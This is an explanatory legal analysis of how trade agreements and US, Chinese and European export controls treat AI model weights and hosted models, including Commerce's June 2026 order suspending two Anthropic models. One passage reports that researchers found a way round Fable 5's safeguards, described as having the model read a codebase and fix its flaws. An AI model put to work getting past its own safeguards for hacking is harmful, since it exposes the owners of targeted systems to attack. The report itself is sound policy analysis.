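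The clauses have large gaps. Neither covers subsidies, so a government may fund only domestic developers. Both chapters also exclude government procurement, so a ministry may refuse to buy foreign models. ITIF, an American think tank, supports the USMCA chapter but lists the procurement exclusion among the chapter's flaws in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026). According to the trade association ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, Canada has publicly floated a "sovereign cloud" for government data, which would rely on the same exclusion. The CPTPP adds an exception for broadcasting.

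### Source code, algorithms and weights

Some governments have required foreign companies to hand over source code before selling software, and companies fear that the code will reach local competitors. The USMCA therefore forbids a member to demand access to the source code of another member's software, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using it. ITIF considers this clause one of the most important commitments in the agreement's digital trade chapter. The CPTPP clause covers only source code, and only in mass-market software that is not used for critical infrastructure.

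Neither chapter defines source code. The term ordinarily means instructions that programmers write in a programming language. Weights don't fit that meaning, since a training process produces them and nobody can read them as instructions. They are closer to a compiled program, which a computer also generates from something people wrote.

The best argument for including weights in the source code clause is that they serve the same function: developers usually change a model by adjusting its weights, much as programmers change a conventional program by editing its source. Weights are also a closed developer's most valuable secret, so a clause against forced disclosure protects little if a government can demand them. These are good reasons to negotiate a new clause, but applying the existing one to weights stretches its wording considerably.

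The USMCA's source code clause also covers algorithms, but it probably doesn't protect model weights, only the code that runs the model and the code that trained it. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Inference fits that definition, but the clause requires that the source code express the algorithm. Suppose a small program scores loan applicants by adding 0.4 times income to 0.6 times savings. If the programmer typed those two numbers into the code, they are part of the algorithm that the code expresses. If the program reads them from a separate file, the code expresses only the method of multiplying and adding. A language model works like the second program, with trillions of numbers in separate files.

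A developer could answer that the multiplication doesn't solve any problem without the numbers, so the algorithm must include them. A tribunal might accept this, since the definition refers to obtaining a result. But the tribunal would then have to explain how source code expresses numbers it doesn't contain.

For a regulator who wants to inspect a foreign model, the clauses matter less than either side sometimes suggests:

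| What the regulator wants | USMCA | CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| To test the model by sending it questions | No restriction | No restriction |
| The training data | Not covered | Not covered |
| The weights | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| The training or inference code, from every developer before sale | Barred, unless the review counts as a "specific" examination | Barred for mass-market software |
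| The same code, while investigating one incident | Allowed, with safeguards against leaks | Allowed if access is not a condition of sale or use |

The USMCA has an express exception that lets regulators and courts obtain code or algorithms "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". *CUSMA 2026*, from the Canadian magazine the Monitor, argues that the clause could still impede efforts to regulate AI. That is plausible for a licensing system that requires every developer to deposit its code before launch, since it is hard to call a standing requirement a "specific" investigation or examination. It is much less plausible when an official examines one named model, even before release. The CPTPP article has no matching exception, so a regulator in a CPTPP country would rely on the article's narrower scope or on the agreement's general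 exceptions.

If these clauses don't cover weights, a government could demand a copy of them as a condition of entering its market. The clauses were meant to stop this kind of forced transfer, and weights are more valuable than source code. Trade secret laws might still protect the developer. ICPA lists an interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights as a possible outcome of the current USMCA review, but has found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in any published government text.

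### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

The WTO members negotiating the Agreement on Electronic Commerce finished its text in 2024, after about five years. The agreement has no clause on source code or on discrimination against digital products. Its main provision for AI models is the ban on customs duties in Article 11.

Article 11 of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce defines electronic transmissions, a term the WTO itself never defined. According to the text in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), an electronic transmission is one made by "any electromagnetic means and includes the content of the transmission". Downloaded weights and hosted models' answers are both content, so members may not charge customs duties on either when it is sent between them. They may still charge internal taxes. Another article preserves each member's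 GATT and GATS commitments, so the agreement does not decide whether a model is a good or a service.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute critical of the agreement, calls the definition vague and thinks it may not cover things like books and films. That reading is hard to reconcile with the definition's express reference to content. The institute also argues that the ban on duties is permanent in practice, because members can amend it only by consensus. They must review it in the fifth year, but they need not change it. However, any member can leave the whole agreement on 60 days' notice. Developing countries can also postpone any provision, including the ban, for up to five years and then extend the delay by two.

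The members first asked the WTO to add the agreement to its rulebook, but this requires consensus, which they did not get. On 28 March 2026, during the Yaoundé conference, 66 of them decided to apply it among themselves for the time being. The joint press release, DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), puts their share of world trade at about 70%. Later WTO texts give the number of participants as 67, probably because they count the EU as well as its 27 member states. China, Japan, the EU, the United Kingdom and Canada participate, but the United States, Brazil and India do not.

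The E-Commerce Agreement was not in force in early December 2026. It takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. At a meeting in June, the coordinators called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible target" for entry into force, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Switzerland is still consulting on whether to ratify, and the consultation closes on 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO: New agreement on digital trade* (2026).

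In the meantime, the e-commerce agreement's legal status is in question. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States insisted at the July General Council that it is not a WTO agreement. Pakistan did not object to its substance but complained that the group behind it was using the WTO's staff and Director-General without the other members' consent. India asked on what institutional basis the arrangements operate, and the group circulated written answers on 24 September.

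The dispute has limited effect on enforcement because an annex copies the WTO's dispute procedure into the agreement. A committee of the agreement's members replaces the WTO body that oversees disputes, and appeals go to arbitration. If Canada charged a duty on K3 after the agreement took effect, China could bring a case without the WTO's permission.

Which promise protects a sale therefore depends on where the two parties are:

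| Sale | Promise against customs duties |
|---|---|
| Moonshot sells K3 to a customer in Japan | RCEP now; the Agreement on Electronic Commerce once in force |
| Moonshot sells K3 to a customer in Canada | The Agreement on Electronic Commerce once in force |
| An American developer sells a model to a customer in Canada | USMCA, if the model or answer is a digital product |
| An American developer sells a model to a customer in the EU | The promise by the US-led group of May 2026 |
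| Moonshot sells K3 to a customer in the United States | None of these |

### The American bilateral deals

The United States has also sought support for a permanent WTO moratorium from individual countries. Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Malaysia committed to support one in their "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade" with the United States, which the Trump administration negotiated while threatening high tariffs. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives lists these six countries and found similar provisions in framework negotiations with Ecuador, the EU, Indonesia, South Korea, Thailand and Switzerland.

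A commitment to support a permanent moratorium is weaker than a promise not to charge duties. However many governments support the moratorium, it cannot be restored while one member objects. Bangladesh could vote for a moratorium that fails and still tax an American model at the border. A direct promise not to charge duties would prevent this, and after Yaoundé the US Trade Representative invited all trading partners to make one outside the WTO. Argentina and Malaysia also participate in the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which will bind them to a direct promise to China and the EU once they ratify it and it takes effect.

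## Weights as software or technology on export control lists

Trade negotiators could leave open what a digital product is, because their commitments on customs duties apply however it is classified. But an exporter has to check whether model weights are on a control list before sending them abroad, and because the lists sort items by type, the exporter first has to decide which type weights are.

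Most export control lists cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and encryption. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the EAR divide items into commodities, software and technology. None of these categories corresponds to the WTO's goods or services, so BIS can treat a file as technology while a WTO panel treats its sale as a service.

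### Instructions or information

The EAR define the three types roughly as follows:

- **Technology** is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It can take any form, and the examples include blueprints, formulae, tables and computer-aided design files.
- **Software** is a collection of one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that someone can convert into a form it can execute.
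- **A commodity** is any article, material or supply that is neither of the other two.

A drive with weights on it therefore counts as two items. The drive is a commodity that rarely needs a licence, and the weights are software or technology.

The software label fits a model's whole release folder, with its code and tokenizer, better than it fits the weights alone. A program is a sequence of instructions, while the weights are only the numbers that the inference code works on. For the same reason, the USMCA's source code clause probably doesn't cover weights. The argument for calling weights software is that users run a model much as they run any other program, and that changing the weights changes what the machine does.

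Classifying weights as technology raises a different problem. Technology means information for developing, making or using some other item. If that item is the model, and the model is mostly its weights, the definition is circular. The item could instead be the working AI system, which nobody can operate without the weights, or the next model, since a company that fine-tunes existing weights needs them to develop its own version. Both readings are plausible, and the second is close to what governments fear when a rival obtains the weights.

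Weights could still count as technology even if people cannot learn anything by reading trillions of numbers, because the definition doesn't require that they can. The EAR include design files among their examples of technology, though few people can read a design file for a 3D printer. BIS's rule on files that let a machine produce a gun covered "software" or "technology" without choosing between them.

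Whether weights are classed as software or technology matters inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the EAR generally treat this as an export to the employee's country, known as a deemed export. The same applies to source code but not to object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. If weights are technology, a laboratory may need a licence before a foreign engineer can work with them, unless the rule for that item makes an exception, but it would not need one if weights are more like object code.

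In January 2025, BIS classified the weights of the most advanced models as technology rather than software by listing them under a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091. An ECCN has a digit for the field, a letter for the type of item and three more digits. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Software entries have a D instead.

### What 4E091 covers

BIS (2025) created the entry in a rule on AI chips and models, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It published the rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, on 15 January. Anyone exporting weights under the rule has to answer four questions.

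**Are the weights closed?** The entry covers only models whose weights the developer has not published.

The entry covers only models whose training took at least 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or one multiplication. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 30,000 such chips would need about five and a half weeks. Training a model that the entry covers therefore requires a very large data centre, either owned or rented.

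ECCN 4E091 does not cover a closed-weight model that is less powerful than the best open-weight model. BIS saw little point in requiring an export license for a model when a more powerful one was free to download. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, describes this as an adjustable threshold based on computing power. The threshold rises only when someone releases an open model trained on more than 10^26 operations, because closed models below that level are already not controlled.

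Kimi K3 probably has not moved the 10^26-operation threshold, despite its size. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes roughly 620 billion operations. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, several times more than developers usually report. This is only an estimate, and further training after the first run would add to the total.

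The rule requires a licence to send the weights to any country, to send them on from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The main licence exception covers recipients headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close partners, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom. The recipient must not be located in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and it must store the weights in a facility that meets certain security guidelines.

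For weights, the exception therefore depends more on where the recipient's parent company is based than on where the servers are. A French company could store an American developer's weights in a sufficiently secure data centre in São Paulo without a licence, but a Brazilian company would have to apply for one to store them in an equally secure data centre in Paris.

#### Models trained abroad

American export law usually covers items that leave the United States or that Americans made. BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which covers items made abroad with American tools, to extend 4E091 to weights that were never in the country. Under this rule, foreign weights are subject to the EAR if they meet the 4E091 description and come from a "complete plant" outside the United States, or a major component of one, that is itself subject to the EAR and listed under certain entries for advanced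 chips and computers.

The word "plant" comes from earlier rules about factories that make chips. For model weights, the plant is a data centre and the product is a file. A Korean company that trains a large closed model in Seoul on listed Nvidia accelerators would need American permission, or an exception, to send the weights to India. It would need neither if it trained the model entirely on equipment outside American jurisdiction.

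A note to the rule specifies that foreign-produced weights under 4E091 include those that someone has trained further or modified, whether by fine-tuning, quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits to shrink the file) or other techniques. Otherwise, a foreign company could avoid the controls by altering a controlled model and calling the result a new one.

BIS also added a warning sign, or "red flag", for cloud providers that help train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside the partner countries. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the weights and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. BIS reasoned that weights are so easy to move that the provider might otherwise help break the law.

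### The legal status of 4E091

Companies were due to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also promised to rescind the rule and issue a replacement.

A press release can stop officials from enforcing a regulation, but does not repeal it. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026). The decision distinguishes the promise to repeal the regulation from the refusal to enforce it.

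GAO found that the repeal was not final. In the web version of its announcement, Commerce wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it wrote that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the formal process was finished. GAO knew of no step that Commerce had taken in that process, and concluded that the rule "remains legally in effect".

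GAO treated the refusal to enforce as a rule in its own right. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can vote to reject them. Commerce argued that it had only described how it planned to use its discretion, as a first step towards a new regulation. GAO disagreed because the instruction applied to every company the original rule covers and Commerce had not offered it for comment as a draft. GAO concluded that the instruction was a settled policy and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

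This lets Congress vote to reject a promise not to enforce a regulation, although the president would have to sign the resolution or Congress would have to override a veto. GAO cannot order Commerce to enforce the regulation.

The rule is still law, although AGORA lists it as "now defunct", which fairly describes what happens in practice. Its legal status matters most to companies that now export the weights of large closed models, because the government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation, and a later administration could change the policy. A company could defend itself by pointing to the 2025 announcement, and would probably have a good argument, but a careful exporter would still want to know whether its model meets the 4E091 description.

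BIS put a rescission on its regulatory agenda in 2025, but no final rule removing 4E091 is known to have appeared by early December 2026. Commerce also drafted a rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, but GMT8 Press' *Industry Alert Delayed, Trump Administration Withdraws Draft Global Export Ban* reports that the department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

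In June 2026 Commerce restricted two Anthropic models by an order to the company, without waiting for a replacement rule. Mayer Brown noted that if the order controls the models themselves, it is the first time Commerce has treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. That would be a broader category than 4E091, which covers a file. A model in this sense might include the code around the weights and a running service, so an exporter could no longer use the file's location to determine whether it needs a license.

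### China's Announcement No. 48

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists only technologies, so officials don't have to choose between technology and software. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Under Chinese law, exporting technology includes sending files, licensing patents and providing technical services to foreign clients.

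On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those prohibited or restricted from export. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 that concern AI, covering large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26.

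#### The draft entries

A large model can fall under the draft because of its size, its training data or its use. A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gives three tests of size and ability in Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*: more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, reports that models above 2 trillion parameters are restricted and mentions no further condition. A model therefore appears to need to meet only one of the three tests.

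| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| A large model that meets one of the three tests | Restricted |
| A large model trained on China's "important data" | Restricted, whatever its size |
| A large model trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited, whatever its size |
| Agent technology above a set level of performance | Restricted |
| The same agent technology, built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited |
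| AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |

China's data security law has a category called "core data", which bears on national security and the most important parts of the economy, and a category one level below it called "important data". A small model trained on core data could never leave China legally, but a much larger one trained on public web pages could leave with a licence.

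The first test uses the same number as 4E091, but the other two make the draft broader. The parameter test matters for models like K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the limit, but probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Chinese developers have built many models like this, with a huge number of parameters but only a small share in use at any moment, so a test based on computing alone would miss some of China's largest models. The draft does not cover K3, however, because Moonshot had already published it.

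China's top-ten test is the hardest to apply because rankings depend on what the tester measures, and a developer's place can change even if its model does not. If a company's model is ninth in March and two rivals release better ones in April, it drops to eleventh and may no longer need a licence. Any strong release, open or closed, can change the ranking, whereas the American threshold can move only when someone publishes a large open model.

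In an interview reported by the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry gave examples of what the draft revision of its technology export control catalogue would cover. The main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A developer that installs a restricted model on servers abroad would be exporting it. If the servers are the developer's own cloud, or the risk is otherwise fairly low, the ministry would grant a licence automatically. Access to a hosted model through an API or an app would not count as an export.

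The spokesperson also excluded lightweight versions of models that run on a customer's own device. This exclusion is harder to explain, because a phone in Jakarta that runs a Chinese model offline has the weights in its memory. One explanation is that the ministry regards the small version as a product made with the technology. In an official Q&A reprinted in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. For models, the line between a technology and a product made with it will be difficult to draw, because a compressed copy of a large model contains much of what makes the original valuable.

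#### Registration before export

The licence rules are still a draft, but a registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. MOFCOM requires exporters of any listed technology to register on its online system before they export, and this includes exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. The duty applies in four situations:

1. The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning the intellectual property.
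2. The exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner of technology in China, or whoever really controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
4. The ministry tells the exporter to register.

On the form, the exporter lists the two parties, the destination country, the technology's intended use and the expected earnings. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for these exports and guard against risks. It doesn't have to approve anything at this stage.

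The first three situations concern legal rights and control, not files. An American fund that bought a controlling stake in a Chinese AI laboratory would trigger the third, even if every copy of the weights stayed in Shanghai. A Chinese developer that sends its weights to servers it rents in Frankfurt does not transfer ownership, license the weights to anyone or come under new control, so on a literal reading it need not register unless the ministry tells it to. Once the revised catalogue takes effect, the same installation would need a licence, though perhaps an automatic one.

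The first known registrants were DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that both had completed the process by 22 October. According to the Yuyuan Tantian commentary, both then published their models and licensed them abroad. State media had an interest in showing that the duty was light, and two successful cases in the first week are weak evidence of how the ministry will treat a sensitive buyer.

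The public could comment until 15 November. No revised catalogue is known to have followed by early December 2026, so the licence requirement is still a proposal and the registration duty still applies. The previous revision took about six months from draft to final text. The lawyer Liu Hongmei, who took part in the discussions before the announcement, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies will still be able to export restricted technologies if they obtain a licence. Companies now mainly want clearer practical guidance, according to the same commentary.

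### Wassenaar, the EU and the UK

Many other countries base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments agree on common controls for weapons and dual-use items. Each government then writes the list into its own law. No entry on the Wassenaar dual-use list, or on the EU and UK lists that closely follow it, is known to name AI model weights. A new entry for weights would be difficult to agree because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member. The EU and the UK have added other advanced technologies to their own lists without waiting for Wassenaar.

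The word "weights" appears in the Wassenaar text in a control on "neural computers" that long predates chatbots. The entry covers machines whose hardware can adjust the weights and number of connections between many computing elements. Software and technology for building such machines are also controlled, but a language model's weights don't help anyone build one.

An exporter in Europe therefore has to ask whether a particular model falls under an entry written for something else. Three are worth checking.

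Export control lists cover software specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, meaning programs that break into computers. They also cover technology for developing such programs. A model fine-tuned to write working exploits could fall under either entry. A general model with the same ability is harder to classify, because "specially designed" suggests a purpose and its developer built it for many uses. On that reading, a developer could avoid the software entry by building a general model that can also hack.

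**Code-breaking.** Another entry covers systems designed to defeat encryption, along with the related software. It raises the same difficulty about purpose.

**Controlled information inside the model.** Suppose a jet engine maker fine-tunes a model on its designs for cooling turbine blades, a kind of technology the lists control. If the model can reproduce the designs when a user asks, then sending the weights abroad also sends the designs, though in a form that is hard to read. The lists control only the information responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. To find out whether a set of weights contains that information, an official would have to question the model, because the file contains only numbers.

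The third ground for control, that the weights contain a controlled blade design, is the most legally secure of the three because it doesn't depend on whether the weights themselves are software or technology. The controlled technology is the design, which the weights only store. This ground would also cover a tiny model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A company that trains a model on its own engineering files may therefore have more reason to worry about existing export law than the developer of a well-known chatbot.

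If no entry fits, the export usually needs no permission, but there are catch-all rules for dangerous uses. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs permission for an unlisted item if the authorities warn that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. The UK has similar rules. The regulation counts sending software or technology electronically as an export, so it covers downloads of either. It doesn't cover downloads of anything else, so a government that classified weights as neither software nor technology could control their export only on a physical drive.

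### One model under every regime

A hypothetical Chinese company in Hangzhou trains a closed model called Heron, which has 1.5 trillion parameters and ranks about fifteenth in the world. The training data is ordinary web text. Training takes 3 × 10^26 operations, and no open-weight model has been trained with more. The company trains Heron on listed Nvidia accelerators in a data centre it rents in Malaysia, copies the weights to Hangzhou, and then offers the model to a Brazilian bank.

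The American rule applies to Heron even before the bank is involved. The weights are closed, exceed the threshold and were produced with listed American equipment, so sending a copy from Malaysia to Hangzhou requires a US licence. The exception isn't available because the recipient is headquartered in China. The sale to Brazil requires another licence because Brazil is not a partner country. Nobody has enforced these requirements since May 2025.

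Heron meets only the computing test in the Chinese draft, which appears to be enough to make it restricted. The company has to register now, before it licenses the model to the bank, and would need an export licence once the revised catalogue takes effect.

| How the bank gets Heron | US: 4E091 as written | China: the October draft | EU and UK lists, if the weights leave from there |
|---|---|---|---|
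| Weights on a drive | Licence | Licence; registration now | No entry for weights |
| Weights by download | Licence | Licence; registration now | No entry for weights |
| Questions to Heron on servers in Hangzhou | No weights move, so 4E091 does not apply | Outside the controls | No weights move |
| Heron on the developer's own servers in São Paulo | Licence | Licence, probably automatic | No entry for weights |

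The São Paulo row shows how differently the United States and China judge the same installation. China would allow it almost at once, because a Chinese company keeps its own model under its control abroad. The United States treats the weights as held by a company based in China, even though the building is in São Paulo.

If the company had never copied the weights to Hangzhou and had sold them directly from Malaysia, the Chinese rule might not apply, because the spokesperson's test is whether technology moves out of China. The ministry could reply that the technology originated in Hangzhou because engineers there designed the training. The American rule would still apply, since it depends on the chips.

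If another developer published an open model trained on 5 × 10^26 operations, Heron would drop out of 4E091 but would stay on the Chinese list, whose computing test is fixed. If the company compressed Heron to run on the bank's phones, the compressed version might stay in 4E091 but drop off the Chinese list. The American note on modified weights expressly includes quantised copies, while China would leave out a lightweight version on a customer's device.

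If the company fine-tuned Heron to write malicious code, China would prohibit exporting the new version. The European entries on intrusion software would also become relevant, because the model would have been specially modified for that purpose.

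## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Sending weights to another country is plainly an export, but most customers of closed models never receive any weights. They send questions to a server, which returns text. From 2009 the US government told companies that this kind of remote use was not an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order treating remote use of two Anthropic models as an export. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

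### Export, release and deemed export

Under the EAR, an export is mainly a shipment or transmission out of the United States, by any method. A company exports a drive by posting it to Brazil, and exports a file by emailing it there or letting a customer there download it. If the customer then sends the item to Peru, that is a reexport, and if the customer gives it to another firm in Brazil, that is an in-country transfer. BIS can require a licence for any of these.

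The deemed-export rule applies when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A company releases it by passing it on in speech or writing, or by letting the person inspect something in a way that reveals it. The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a release to an engineer who was born in India and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada. If she has become a permanent resident of the United States, she isn't a foreign person and the company needs no licence for her.

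A release has to reveal something. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, quotes BIS's explanation of its 2016 definitions, in which "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and neither is potential access to technology. For example, a visitor who walks past a sealed machine doesn't learn how to build one.

Object code stays outside the deemed-export rule, but sending it to a foreign engineer's home country is still an ordinary export.

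### What BIS told cloud companies

When companies began renting out computing over the internet, they asked BIS whether their foreign customers were receiving exports. BIS answers such questions in advisory opinions, which are letters to the company that asked. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR. The provider performs a service, and the customer receives the results but not the machines or software that produced them. A 2011 opinion dealt with deemed exports in cloud computing, and BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014.

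According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS applied this to software by letting companies host a program on an American server for foreigners to use remotely, as long as the users couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

A hosted model meets most of these conditions easily. The user can't download the weights and normally sees none of the provider's own code. An API key only lets the customer's software send requests, unlike a licence key, which unlocks a copy that the customer holds. It is less certain that a hosted model meets the condition about controlled technology, because a model can write almost anything, including information that the EAR control.

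BIS can reverse its advisory opinions, which are not regulations. But Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these three and that BIS still has them on its website. Courts no longer defer to agencies on unclear statutes, so if BIS suddenly reversed its position in a letter to one company, it would have to persuade a judge on the merits.

### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a few days before the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, partly to prevent its use for hacking. Some of these are lifted in Mythos 5, which went to far fewer customers.

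A US company, reportedly Amazon, then told senior officials that researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. People disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought the method could make a cyber weapon work, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

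#### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a named kind of transaction. BIS can send one without publishing it or asking for comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

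The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, regardless of the buyer, and before any release to a foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), based on Bloomberg's copy of the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports a 90-minute deadline.

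Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- **Interim controls.** A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

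The military-intelligence ground applies even to items that aren't on the control list, so Commerce could rely on it even though it had stopped enforcing ECCN 4E091, the entry for advanced closed weights. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that Lutnick named the risk of such diversion in the letter.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. A provider knows an account's email address and payment card, which don't show citizenship. It knows even less about people who use its models inside other companies' products. For example, if a Seattle firm connects its helpdesk software to Fable 5 and a Canadian employee asks the helpdesk a question, Anthropic sees only a request from the firm. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such hidden connections,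 including software that switches to the newest model automatically.

#### Partial relief and withdrawal

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress told Lutnick on 18 June that the order was a significant new use of export powers and raised important questions for the rest of the industry. On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees.

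Fable 5 stayed under the order even though it was the version with more safeguards. This makes more sense if the concern is who uses the model rather than what it can do, because the government knew the listed organisations but couldn't know Fable's public users.

On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on releasing Anthropic's current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

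### Commerce's likely argument

Lutnick did not explain in the order why using a model is an export. If Commerce had to defend the order in court, its argument would probably run as follows:

1. An AI model is technology subject to the EAR.
2. A foreign person who uses the model receives a release of that technology.
3. Even if a single answer reveals little, a user with enough answers can train a copy, so access is as good as transfer.

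#### Is a model technology?

Technology under the EAR has to be information for some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify one, as Mayer Brown points out. Hacking tools are the obvious candidate, given the reason for the order, but a model that can help write them is also useful for thousands of other things, and programmers wrote hacking tools for decades without one. Commerce could cite the word "models" in the EAR's list of forms that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996, when it almost certainly didn't refer to chatbots.

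Commerce could instead classify the model as software. Section 744.22 would still apply because it covers any item, and Commerce would no longer need to say what the model is information for. But a model's weights are closer to object code than to source code, and giving a foreign person object code inside the United States is not a deemed export, so Commerce would lose its control over sharing the weights with foreign nationals in the country. The 2018 Act's interim controls apply to technologies, so they would also become a weaker legal basis for regulating the model.

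The Harvard Law Review essay suggests a defence for Anthropic based on the EAR's exclusion of widely disseminated software. This defence seems weak for Fable 5, because Anthropic had made the model widely available to use but had never released the software to the public.

#### Does using a model release it?

The weakest step in the argument that using a hosted model counts as an export is the claim that use releases technology. A release has to reveal technology, but a user sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. A user who has read a thousand of Fable's answers still doesn't know what any of its weights are. The cloud opinions support the same conclusion.

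Unlike the public, Anthropic's foreign engineers work directly with the weights, so giving them access probably is a release, as both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein conclude. If Lutnick had controlled only the weights, the order would have had a much firmer legal basis, but it would not have covered the public's use of the models at all. Rozenshtein points out that it might also have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June removed that difficulty for Mythos 5.

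When a server in Virginia sends an answer to a user in Lyon, the answer leaves the United States, so Commerce doesn't need the deemed-export rule for users abroad. But the licence Lutnick required is for the model, and under the cloud opinions, sending the results of a computation abroad does not export the computer or program that produced them.

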